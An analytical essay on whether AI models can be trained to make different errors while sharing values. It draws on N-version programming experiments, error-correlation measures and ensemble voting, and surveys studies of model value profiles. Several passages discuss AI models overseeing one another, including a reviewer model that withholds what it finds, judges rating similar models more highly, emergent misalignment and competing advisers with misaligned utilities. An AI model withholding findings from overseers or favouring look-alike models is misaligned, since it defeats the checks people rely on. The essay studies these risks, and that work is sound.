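# Whether AI models can be trained to make different errors without acquiring different values

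## Why AI systems with different errors but shared values are wanted

Developers train modern AI models with an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them, until the network's outputs fit a body of examples or earn a high score. Training gives a model both competence and values. Competence is how well the model does tasks that have a right answer or a measurable result, such as writing code that passes its tests. Values here are the model's stable tendencies, as shown in its behaviour, to favour some outcomes and kinds of conduct over others, and the term implies nothing about inner experience. An example is a tendency to report security holes reliably, across many settings, even when the client would rather not hear about them.

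Different errors and shared values both matter when several models do or check the same work. One model might write a program while another reviews it, or three models might read the same X-ray and the hospital might take the majority answer. This helps only if the models do not all fail on the same cases, so developers have a reason to vary the training data, the design of the network or the goal of training. But the same changes can alter what a model is disposed to do. For example, fine-tuning on one narrow task can make a model misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. A developer who trains models to make different errors may therefore also give them different values.

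deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, take the checking arrangement about as far as it goes. They borrow a result from distributed computing: a network of 3f + 1 machines can agree on a correct output even if f of them send arbitrary or malicious messages. Four AI modules could therefore tolerate one bad one. Identical copies would all fail in the same way, so they recommend modules with different architectures, training data or random starting points. In one of their examples a self-driving car polls five modules about an object on the road. Four take it for a plastic bag, one takes it for a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. That is the right outcome if the four are right. If the four share a blind spot, the vote has just silenced the only module that saw the pedestrian.

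AI safety more widely also depends on how correlated failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm requires all ten to fail. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, the same as with a single safeguard.

### What a vote is worth

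Suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no questions, each gets 10% of them wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority answer is wrong when exactly two models err, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, or when all three do, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The majority vote is therefore wrong on 2.8% of questions, compared with 10% for a single model.

Now suppose some questions are hard for every model. Each model fails with probability 0.01 on 90% of questions and 0.91 on the remaining 10%, so its overall error rate is still 10% (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1). A majority vote of the three models is now wrong on about 0.03% of the easy questions and 97.7% of the hard ones, or about 9.8% overall. The two extra models therefore reduce the error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Adding two more raises it slightly, to about 9.9%, because each model is usually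 wrong on the hard questions, and a larger group is then more likely to have a wrong majority.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule at NASA. Write θ(x) for the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x; this is the difficulty of x. If two teams really do work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on that one input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the mean of the squares, and the mean of the squares is always the square of the mean plus the variance. Hence the identity, which Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, set out in its cleanest form:

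P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.0729, so two models fail together on 8.3% of questions, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Once one model has failed, the other fails with probability 0.83. Models that don't copy one another and are independent in every ordinary sense can still fail together this way, because some questions are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, leaving aside inputs that never come up. They also calculated the size of the effect for an invented spread of difficulty that they thought was reasonable. Five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but with that spread of difficulty it took seventeen.

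In theory, using different methods can avoid this problem. The variance term arises when all the programs come from one population, written by one method. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. In Popov and Littlewood's restatement of the result, a covariance replaces the variance, so the chance that both programs fail is the product of the two mean failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If what is hard for one method is easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Here is the running example again, with a third case in which each model has its own separate tenth of hard questions.

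| Three models, each wrong on 10% of questions | Two given models both fail | The majority vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| The same hard tenth for all three | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| A different hard tenth for each | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Developers want models that make different errors but share the same values. Models have competence diversity when they get different cases wrong at similar overall accuracy. The opposite is error correlation, the extent to which two models fail on the same cases beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If the theory carries over from programs to trained models, repeating a training run resembles drawing twice from one population, so on average the two models will fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Making them fail together less often than that requires a change of training method,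 which might also change their values.

### The 1986 experiment

Software engineers used majority voting among programs decades before anyone applied it to language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, separate teams write different programs to one specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output. The argument for it assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes, so their programs would seldom fail on the same input.

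*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first test of that assumption. Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each received fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. All 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

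Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One from Virginia and one from Irvine did so 325 times, while their individual failure rates would predict about two joint failures under independence.

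The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but false at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistakes to parts of the problem that were just hard, rather than to the specification, which an earlier experiment had already debugged. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar, which fits the shared difficulty that θ(x) describes.

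The result angered some proponents of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis and his former students. They objected that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a proper development process would have removed the common faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. A better answer comes from a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

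Voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data, and they cautioned against concluding that it is useless. An average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average trio failed on about 40. But if the programs had failed independently, the same individual failure counts would imply that a trio failed on only roughly one input in a million.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models, in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. The main cause was a geometry mistake that appeared across languages and vendors. Many programs computed the circle through three points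 when the specification needed the smallest circle containing them. Having programs vote in groups of three cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues count as strong evidence for the technique. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program total, and any vote will remove an outlier like that. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as the clusters of shared failures contain, so voting removed the failures of the occasional broken program but not those caused by the common mistake.

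Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures. If AI models behave likewise, small adjustments to training will add little competence diversity, and developers will try larger ones.

### Nobody hands a model its specification

The analogy between programs and models fails in one respect, because the 1986 teams were given a specification. Most of the difficulty with values comes from this difference. All 27 programmers knew what the program was meant to do, and every fault was a failure to do it. Some earlier researchers varied the specification to guard against mistakes in it, but they could keep its meaning the same. One group wrote two specifications in a formal language and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote code.

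A model learns its goals, along with everything else, in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict each next word or word fragment in a very large corpus of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a program, person or other model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Often the score comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on human judgements. Dung and Mai describe the usual pipeline as these stages in order, and say that the model gains most of its capabilities in pretraining and the later stages draw them out.

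A training recipe is the combination of data, architecture (the layout of the network) and objective (the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes). The seed is the random starting point of a run, so running one recipe with two seeds produces two different models. A persona is a character whose traits a language model can adopt in its answers. The pretraining corpus includes the words of doctors, swindlers and customer-service staff, and a model trained on it can write like any of them.

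Developers never install a goal in a model directly. Some write down the conduct they want, and in one method an AI evaluator scores outputs against a written "constitution". But the document influences the model only through the scores, and the model's values are whatever tendencies result from the training adjustments. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating training as a random process whose outcome includes the model's utility function, a mathematical representation of what it favours. On that view, a new training recipe changes the model's goal as well as its errors, as if each programmer in the 1986 experiment had worked from a slightly different specification that nobody had read.

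Value diversity means differences between models in their values, and a value shift is a change in a model's values caused by a change in its training. Both make it harder to use models to check each other's work. When three models with the same aim split two to one, at least one has made a mistake, and it is sensible to guess that it was the one in the minority. If their aims may differ, the same split could mean that one or two of the models have a different aim. The problem is worse when one model reviews another's work than when several vote, since there may be no third opinion. A reviewer that spots different bugs is useful, but if it sometimes withholds what it finds, it may be worse than no reviewer, because people are less careful when they think somebody is checking.

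Shared values help only if they are acceptable. Three models with the same bad disposition will misbehave on the same occasions, and the Eckhardt-Lee identity applies to misconduct as well as to bugs. A developer who cannot tell whether the shared values are good has some reason to hedge by giving the models different values.

### Three meanings of "separable"

People who ask whether competence and values are separable may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one can provide no support for another.

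Errors and values are **separable in principle** if, for any pattern of errors and any set of values, some possible model has both. This could be true even if no training method ever produced most of these models.

Errors and values are **separable in practice** if a known method can change which cases a model gets wrong without changing its values, or change its values without changing which cases it gets wrong. Showing this requires measuring both errors and values in the same models, before and after the change. It isn't enough to find two models that make different errors but give similar answers on one values questionnaire, because the questionnaire may miss the values that changed.

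A value shift is **predictable** if the developer can say before training that a given change will cause it. Predicting a shift is useful even if the developer can't stop the change from causing it, because the developer could skip the change, correct for the shift afterwards, or keep the model away from work where the shift matters.

If a training method reliably left values unchanged, its effect on values would also be predictable, because the forecast would always be "no change". Showing that errors and values are separable in principle provides neither a reliable method nor a way to predict its effects. This is the least useful of the three claims for someone assembling a panel of models to check one another, and probably the easiest to believe.

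### The case for different values

Some researchers want the values to differ too. Collina and colleagues make the most careful argument for this in their paper on competition. They imagine a user, Alice, who must choose an action without knowing some relevant fact about the world. She can consult several AI models that know more than she does, but each has its own utility function over her actions, and none shares hers. Each provider commits in advance to a rule for how its model will converse, and Alice makes the best use she can of the models. They analyze how well she does in a Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own rule.

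Their main assumption is that Alice's utility function lies in or near the convex hull of the models' utility functions, which is the set of all weighted averages of those functions. Formally, there are non-negative weights wᵢ and a constant c such that Σ wᵢUᵢ + c stays within a small ε of Alice's utility for every action and every state of the world. If this holds, and if a perfectly aligned model could have led Alice to her best action, then she reaches that action in every equilibrium.

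In the exact case, Alice's utility is a weighted average of the models' utilities. If she did worse in equilibrium than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, at least one model with a positive weight would also do worse than it would if she were fully informed. Its provider could then gain by informing her fully, so this could not be an equilibrium. Two further results relax the conditions. In one, Alice reports her expectations truthfully and chooses with some noise. In the other, she tries every model, then uses only the one that serves her best.

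In their example, a doctor consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's utility depends on the patient's recovery, plus a small bonus for its own sponsor's drugs. Each drug has a single maker, so averaging across the models gives every drug the same bonus. The average is therefore the doctor's own utility plus a constant, which leads to the same decisions. This fails if one company stays out of the market, because the average is then biased against that company's drugs. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the models share.

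The models' values therefore have to differ in such a way that their biases surround the user's interests. Collina and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. If each model's utility function is a noisy attempt at the user's, correct on average, then a large enough collection of attempts will almost surely have the user's function close to its convex hull. But the attempts may not be correct on average. Models whose makers draw on the same internet text and similar raters could all err in the same direction, much as programs shared bugs in the 1986 problem.

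The experiments support the geometric claim, that a weighted average of imperfectly aligned AIs can match a person's values, more strongly than the claim that competition among those AIs helps the user. A language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that represented the human, then under up to 100 rephrasings of that prompt that represented imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted average of the rephrasings matched the "human" judgements substantially better than any single rephrasing did. However, rephrasing a prompt is a mild variation, so this result is weak evidence about separately trained models. The conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* reports that, in simulations, competition reliably helped the user when the hull condition held but did not always help when the condition failed. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) separately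 examines the case of a single misaligned adviser, where there is no competitive pressure.

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's work on computability that nobody can fully align a sufficiently general AI. It concludes that people should cultivate "agentic neurodivergence", meaning competing AIs with unrelated or only partly overlapping goals that keep one another in check. The claim that full alignment is impossible is open to doubt, because undecidability results rule out only a single procedure that settles the behaviour of every possible program. They do not show that any particular system is misaligned, or that nobody could verify a system built to be verifiable.

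Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues claim that if agents are independent and have orthogonal objectives, the probability that all of them turn harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. The main assumption here is independence, which Knight and Leveson tested and rejected for programs, and which nobody has established for the values of AI models. Even if the assumption holds, all the agents turning harmful at once may be the wrong event to worry about. If ten independent agents each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65%. Which probability matters depends on whether nine decent agents can stop a harmful one, so the proposal needs an argument about the agents' relative power as well as their diversity.

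King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports on an experiment in which ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models debated provocative questions, such as how to end the exploitation of nature even if that required radical changes to civilisation. During the debates, a human or a deliberately subversive model tried to change the models' positions. The commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same rigidity made them harder to correct once off course. Open models changed their positions more easily and produced a wider range of views. The experiment is evidence about how prompted models argue, but it did not measure whether their failures are independent.

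Neither proposal gives a reason to welcome an accidental shift in values. The guarantee in the competition model depends on where the AI models' values lie relative to the user's. A developer who changes a training recipe only to get different errors, without measuring the effect on values, does not know whether the new model has brought the hull of the models' values closer to the user's or has only added another model with the same bias as the rest.

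## What makes models err differently

A developer who changes a training recipe to get different mistakes needs to measure whether the change worked. Counting disagreements isn't enough, because the count also depends on how accurate the models are. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, and less accurate models can disagree more often. Researchers use several measures of error correlation, and their findings seem to conflict partly because they chose different measures.

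### Measuring error correlation

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70, only A is right on 10, only B is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on only 4 questions (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they fail together more often than chance.

The simplest measure is the correlation of error indicators, which are 1 for each question a model gets wrong and 0 for each question it gets right. For A and B, this is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.375. Independent errors give 0, and models that fail on exactly the same questions score 1. Two models with the same hard tenth of questions, as in the earlier voting example, would score 0.81.

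This correlation ignores which wrong answer each model gives. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at the questions that both models get wrong and counted how often the two pick the same wrong option. If A and B pick the same option on six of the ten questions they both miss, their agreement is 0.6, whereas picking at random among three wrong options would give a third. But this measure ignores how often the models fail together, so a pair that does so once in a thousand questions, with the same wrong answer, gets the maximum score of 1.

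Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, put both kinds of information into one score, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A language model gives each option a probability. For observed agreement, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products, and average over all questions. The result is the chance that the models would give the same answer, right or wrong, if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two independent models would reach:

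p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

Here p̄ is the average probability a model gives the right option, and n is the number of options. Dividing by n − 1 assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. If only the final answers are available, the chosen option is given probability 1. A and B then have an observed agreement of 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76 and a chance agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so κ is 0.107 / 0.347, or 0.31. The table shows how the scores change with the number of shared wrong answers.

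| Same wrong answer on ... of the ten joint failures | none | six | all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of error indicators | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| CAPA | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

With only two options, the numerator of the CAPA formula is twice the covariance between the two models' chances of being right. The same covariance determines how often programs written by different methods fail together. Two identical models that assign a probability of 0.6 to the right answer on every question score exactly 0, because no question is harder for them than any other. A low CAPA score can therefore mean that two models are uncertain rather than different.

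Shared wrong answers matter most when one model marks another's work, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to mark it correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B only 67%, although they scored 41% and 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

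Plain disagreement is the measure most likely to mislead. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (a different Kim), explains why with an identity that holds for any pair of models:

average error rate = share both wrong + ½ × share exactly one wrong

For A and B this is 0.2 = 0.1 + ½ × 0.2. At a fixed average accuracy, more disagreement means fewer joint failures, but if accuracy can vary, disagreement also rises when the models get worse. One diversity score in the audit, the share of questions that at least one model in a pair gets wrong, ranked groups of three models almost exactly as their average error rate did (rank correlation 0.991), so a developer who picked a panel for its high score would be picking less accurate models.

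### The levers in image classification

Image classifiers provide the most direct evidence that training choices can make errors differ. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 of them, some of which they trained and some of which they collected. Their reference model was a ResNet-50, a standard network trained to label the photographs in a collection called ImageNet. They sorted the other models by how far their training departed from the reference:

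- a new seed and nothing else
- different hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the learning rate (51 models)
- a different architecture, with the same data and type of objective (17)
- a different objective on the same data (2)
- a different and much larger dataset (12)

Errors diverged more at each step down this list, as measured by the share of images that exactly one of the two models labeled correctly. Differences in accuracy can also raise this measure of disagreement, but Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues limited the main comparison to models that were 74% to 78% accurate.

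The model most unlike the reference, ResNet-50, was ALIGN, which learned to match images with text from a separately collected dataset. ResNet-50 scored 76.5%, ALIGN scored 75.5%, and the two combined scored 83.4%. When they disagree, the combination in effect uses the more confident model's answer. Choosing between them at random would give their average, 76.0%. The extra 7.4 points must come from images that exactly one model gets right. Choosing correctly on all of those images would beat random choice by only half their number, so they must make up at least about 15% of the test. The more confident model must also usually have been the correct one on those images.

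Some of the differences depended on subject matter. CLIP, another model trained on images and text, did better on man-made things, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed from the reference only in architecture also had their own strengths, but these did not correspond to particular classes of image. Earlier work had suggested that a weaker image model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong, but adding models that scored no higher than 77.4% to one that scored 82.9% raised the group's score to as much as 86.7%.

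The study changed the objective alone for only two models, and the pairs whose errors differed most tended to differ in both objective and dataset. The study therefore can't show how much of ALIGN's usefulness came from the different data and how much from the different task.

### Language models from different companies

Most language-model studies compare models that companies have already released. Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third expected by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. The chance rates hold only if every wrong option is equally tempting, which is hardly ever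 true of a well-written question, so some of the gap arises because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

Kim and colleagues ran a regression to see which pairs agreed most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more than an average pair. On HELM, which lacks reliable data on architecture, the same difference in accuracy was associated with 13.5 points more agreement, and a shared developer with only 2.2. "Same architecture" is a loose label here, since models that share one may also share training data, or even be modified copies of a single base model.

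A model's company name can also be a poor guide to its origins. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong (about 22% of all questions). Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

To study the effect of capability, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 released models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both test sets. Stronger models are usually more confident, which could raise CAPA by itself, but the trend also appeared when the researchers used only the models' final answers. A measure of the distance between probability distributions, which did not correct for accuracy, showed no clear trend. Similarity was nearly the same on easy and hard questions, so the researchers concluded that question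 difficulty does not explain the rise.

The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers fine-tune on instructions paired with good responses, than among base models. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because different companies use similar instruction data. Similar training on values may also contribute.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which compare each word with the others in the text. Mamba models instead carry forward a compressed summary of the text so far. Goel and colleagues also compared a Mamba model from the Falcon family with a Falcon transformer, and both with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar size and accuracy.

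| CAPA between | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Goel and colleagues concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, because the two Falcon models stayed fairly similar despite their different architectures. That seems to understate architecture's effect. In all four comparisons with a model outside the Falcon family, the Falcon transformer's similarity score was more than twice Falcon Mamba's. The least similar pairs differed in both family and architecture, much as the most divergent image models differed in both data and objective. However, this evidence comes from two versions of one Mamba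 model, whose training data may differ from the Falcon transformer's.

### What panels of language models gain

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. The models' majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although that figure is high partly because of how it is calculated if it includes questions that only one or two models missed.

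Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority vote's poor showing to correlated errors, but that is only part of the explanation. The 15 models averaged about 74.6%, and the vote scored almost ten points higher, beating all but four of them. It lost to the best model partly because it gave that model's answers no more weight than those of a model scoring 57.7%. Correlation still lowered the vote's accuracy considerably, since 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

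Two other findings by Manrique and colleagues are weaker than they look. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which they take to mean that the group collectively "knows" the answer. But at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The researchers also found that models clustered by capability rather than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the clustering used raw agreement, which is higher among accurate models even if their errors are independent.

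Kim's audit covered many more panels: all 31,900 groups of two, three or four models from a pool of 30, on a set of difficult exam questions. Majority voting beat the best member in 9.98% of the groups of three. The figure rises to 18.71% if the user has to choose the best member using half the questions and the comparison is made on the other half, which is closer to real life. The pooled rate for all group sizes, 1.27%, is misleadingly low because the audit requires an answer to get more than half the votes, so a pair can never beat its better member and a group of four fails on every tie. Once Kim controlled for accuracy, groups that shared more failures gained less from voting. This effect was consistent in direction but modest, and its size depended on the models and questions.

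Errors appear to be much more correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three fairly old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three amount to one oracle with some noise. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even unrelated forecasts can produce correlated errors. If two forecasters who knew nothing chose their numbers independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro points out that people's forecasting errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison works only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way on similar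 questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault.

Models look less alike on calculations. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 everyday calculation problems and marked each answer right or wrong. The models scored 45% to 63%, and their results correlated at about 0.40 to 0.65. When models failed on the same problem, they often failed in different ways, such as rounding badly or choosing the wrong formula. A reviewer who sees two different wrong answers at least knows that something needs checking.

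Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models would fail together from the way they write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed the answers of each pair of models both separately and joined together. If joining two texts saves a lot of space, the texts have many patterns in common. The distance between texts x and y, where C is compressed length, is

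(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

They adjusted this score for the score on the same texts with their bytes shuffled, so that it would reflect the order of the text rather than which characters it contained. They measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. To estimate chance agreement, they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to each question, which accounts for wrong answers that many models tend to choose.

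Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer failures. After Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and for similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failures was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. Without the control for meaning, the average was −0.148 (−0.245 to −0.050). These effects are small, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. The method could still help someone choose among existing models before running a labelled test, but it doesn't show how to train a model that would score as different.

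### Why the image and language results look opposed

Image models trained in different ways worked well as a pair, while language models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions, and more so as they improve. These findings are largely compatible because the studies measured different things. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues held accuracy nearly constant and tested the effect of changing the training method. The language studies mostly measured how similarity varies with accuracy among models whose training methods may be much alike. A change of method could reduce error correlation at every level of accuracy even while errors across the industry become more correlated.

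The companies probably train their models in similar ways. Nearly all of the models are transformers pretrained on text, much of it from the same public internet. Of the differences listed in the image study, two such models might differ in seed, hyperparameters and details of architecture, but only partly in data and hardly at all in pretraining objective. Before 2021, accurate image models all seemed to make similar mistakes, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspected that this was because the best ones had all learned in similar ways. It is still uncertain whether language models trained on really different data would diverge as much as image models did, since companies publish little about what they train on.

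The studies also combined answers differently. ResNet-50 and ALIGN were about equally accurate, and their disagreements could be settled by comparing the models' confidence. Under the voting rule in Kim's audit, the same two models could not have beaten the 76.5% that ResNet-50 scored alone. The Colombian panel mixed strong and weak models and counted every vote equally. So comparing the 83.4% in one study with the 84.3% in the other is little help in judging whether images or language produce more correlated errors.

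It is harder to explain why more capable models make more similar errors. Developers may be copying one another's methods, or accurate models may converge on the same few remaining failures however they learn. Some of those failures may be due to the questions. Manrique and colleagues found that some of the hardest questions on Colombian law relied on a document missing from the prompt, one was about a ruling too recent for the models' training data, and one had a misprinted option. Any competent model is likely to get these wrong. As accuracy rises, such questions account for a larger share of the remaining errors, so error correlation goes up even if the models have become no more alike.

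Controlled training experiments would separate these explanations, and researchers have done more of them on image models than on language models. They varied the seed and the hyperparameters of image models while keeping everything else fixed, and compared architectures trained on the same data. For image models, the evidence on the training objective alone comes from two models, and the effect of the dataset was not separated from that of the objective. In the language studies described here, the evidence on developer, architecture and instruction tuning all comes from comparing released models, which also differ in many other ways.

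Goel and colleagues report one small controlled result for language models. Fine-tuning on a different random subset of the same data changed about 11% of a model's answers to two-option questions. Their models reached about 86% accuracy when fine-tuned on correct answers, and two models with that accuracy and independent errors would disagree on about 24% of questions. As a rough estimate, a fresh sample of the same data therefore produces less than half the disagreement that independent errors would. If the order found for image models also holds for language models, a developer who wants more disagreement will have to change the objective, the dataset, or both.

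## Whether models that err differently also hold different values

Language models from the same developer tend to share more errors, and so do more capable models. If their values cluster in the same way, a developer who picks two models for their different errors may also be picking different values. Several studies have compared the values of released models, but neither these nor the error studies described above measured both error similarity and value similarity on the same models, so the comparison has to draw on separate studies.

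### How researchers obtain a value profile

A value profile is a set of numbers that summarizes what a model favours across many situations. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) built profiles from forced choices between two states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked the model which it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They also asked each question with the options swapped, to cancel out any bias toward the first.

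A model may choose differently when asked again, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. Fitting works backwards, by finding the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. The fitted means are the model's profile.

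A forced choice doesn't allow the answer "it depends", so a model with no settled preference still gets a score. A model that always picks the first option will look completely indifferent when the researchers ask each question in both orders. Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the fitted utilities only partly predict open-ended answers. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the researchers note that it may deny any such preference if asked directly.

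Another method is to let models answer freely and classify the answers afterwards. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used it in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had shown in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a user request for each pair that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also had each request rewritten to lean towards one value or the other. After filtering, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

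Twelve models answered the requests. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated judge placed each model's answer on the scale. Separately, Claude 4 Opus named the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the other models did, and software sorted these into 26 categories. The counts in each category form each model's profile.

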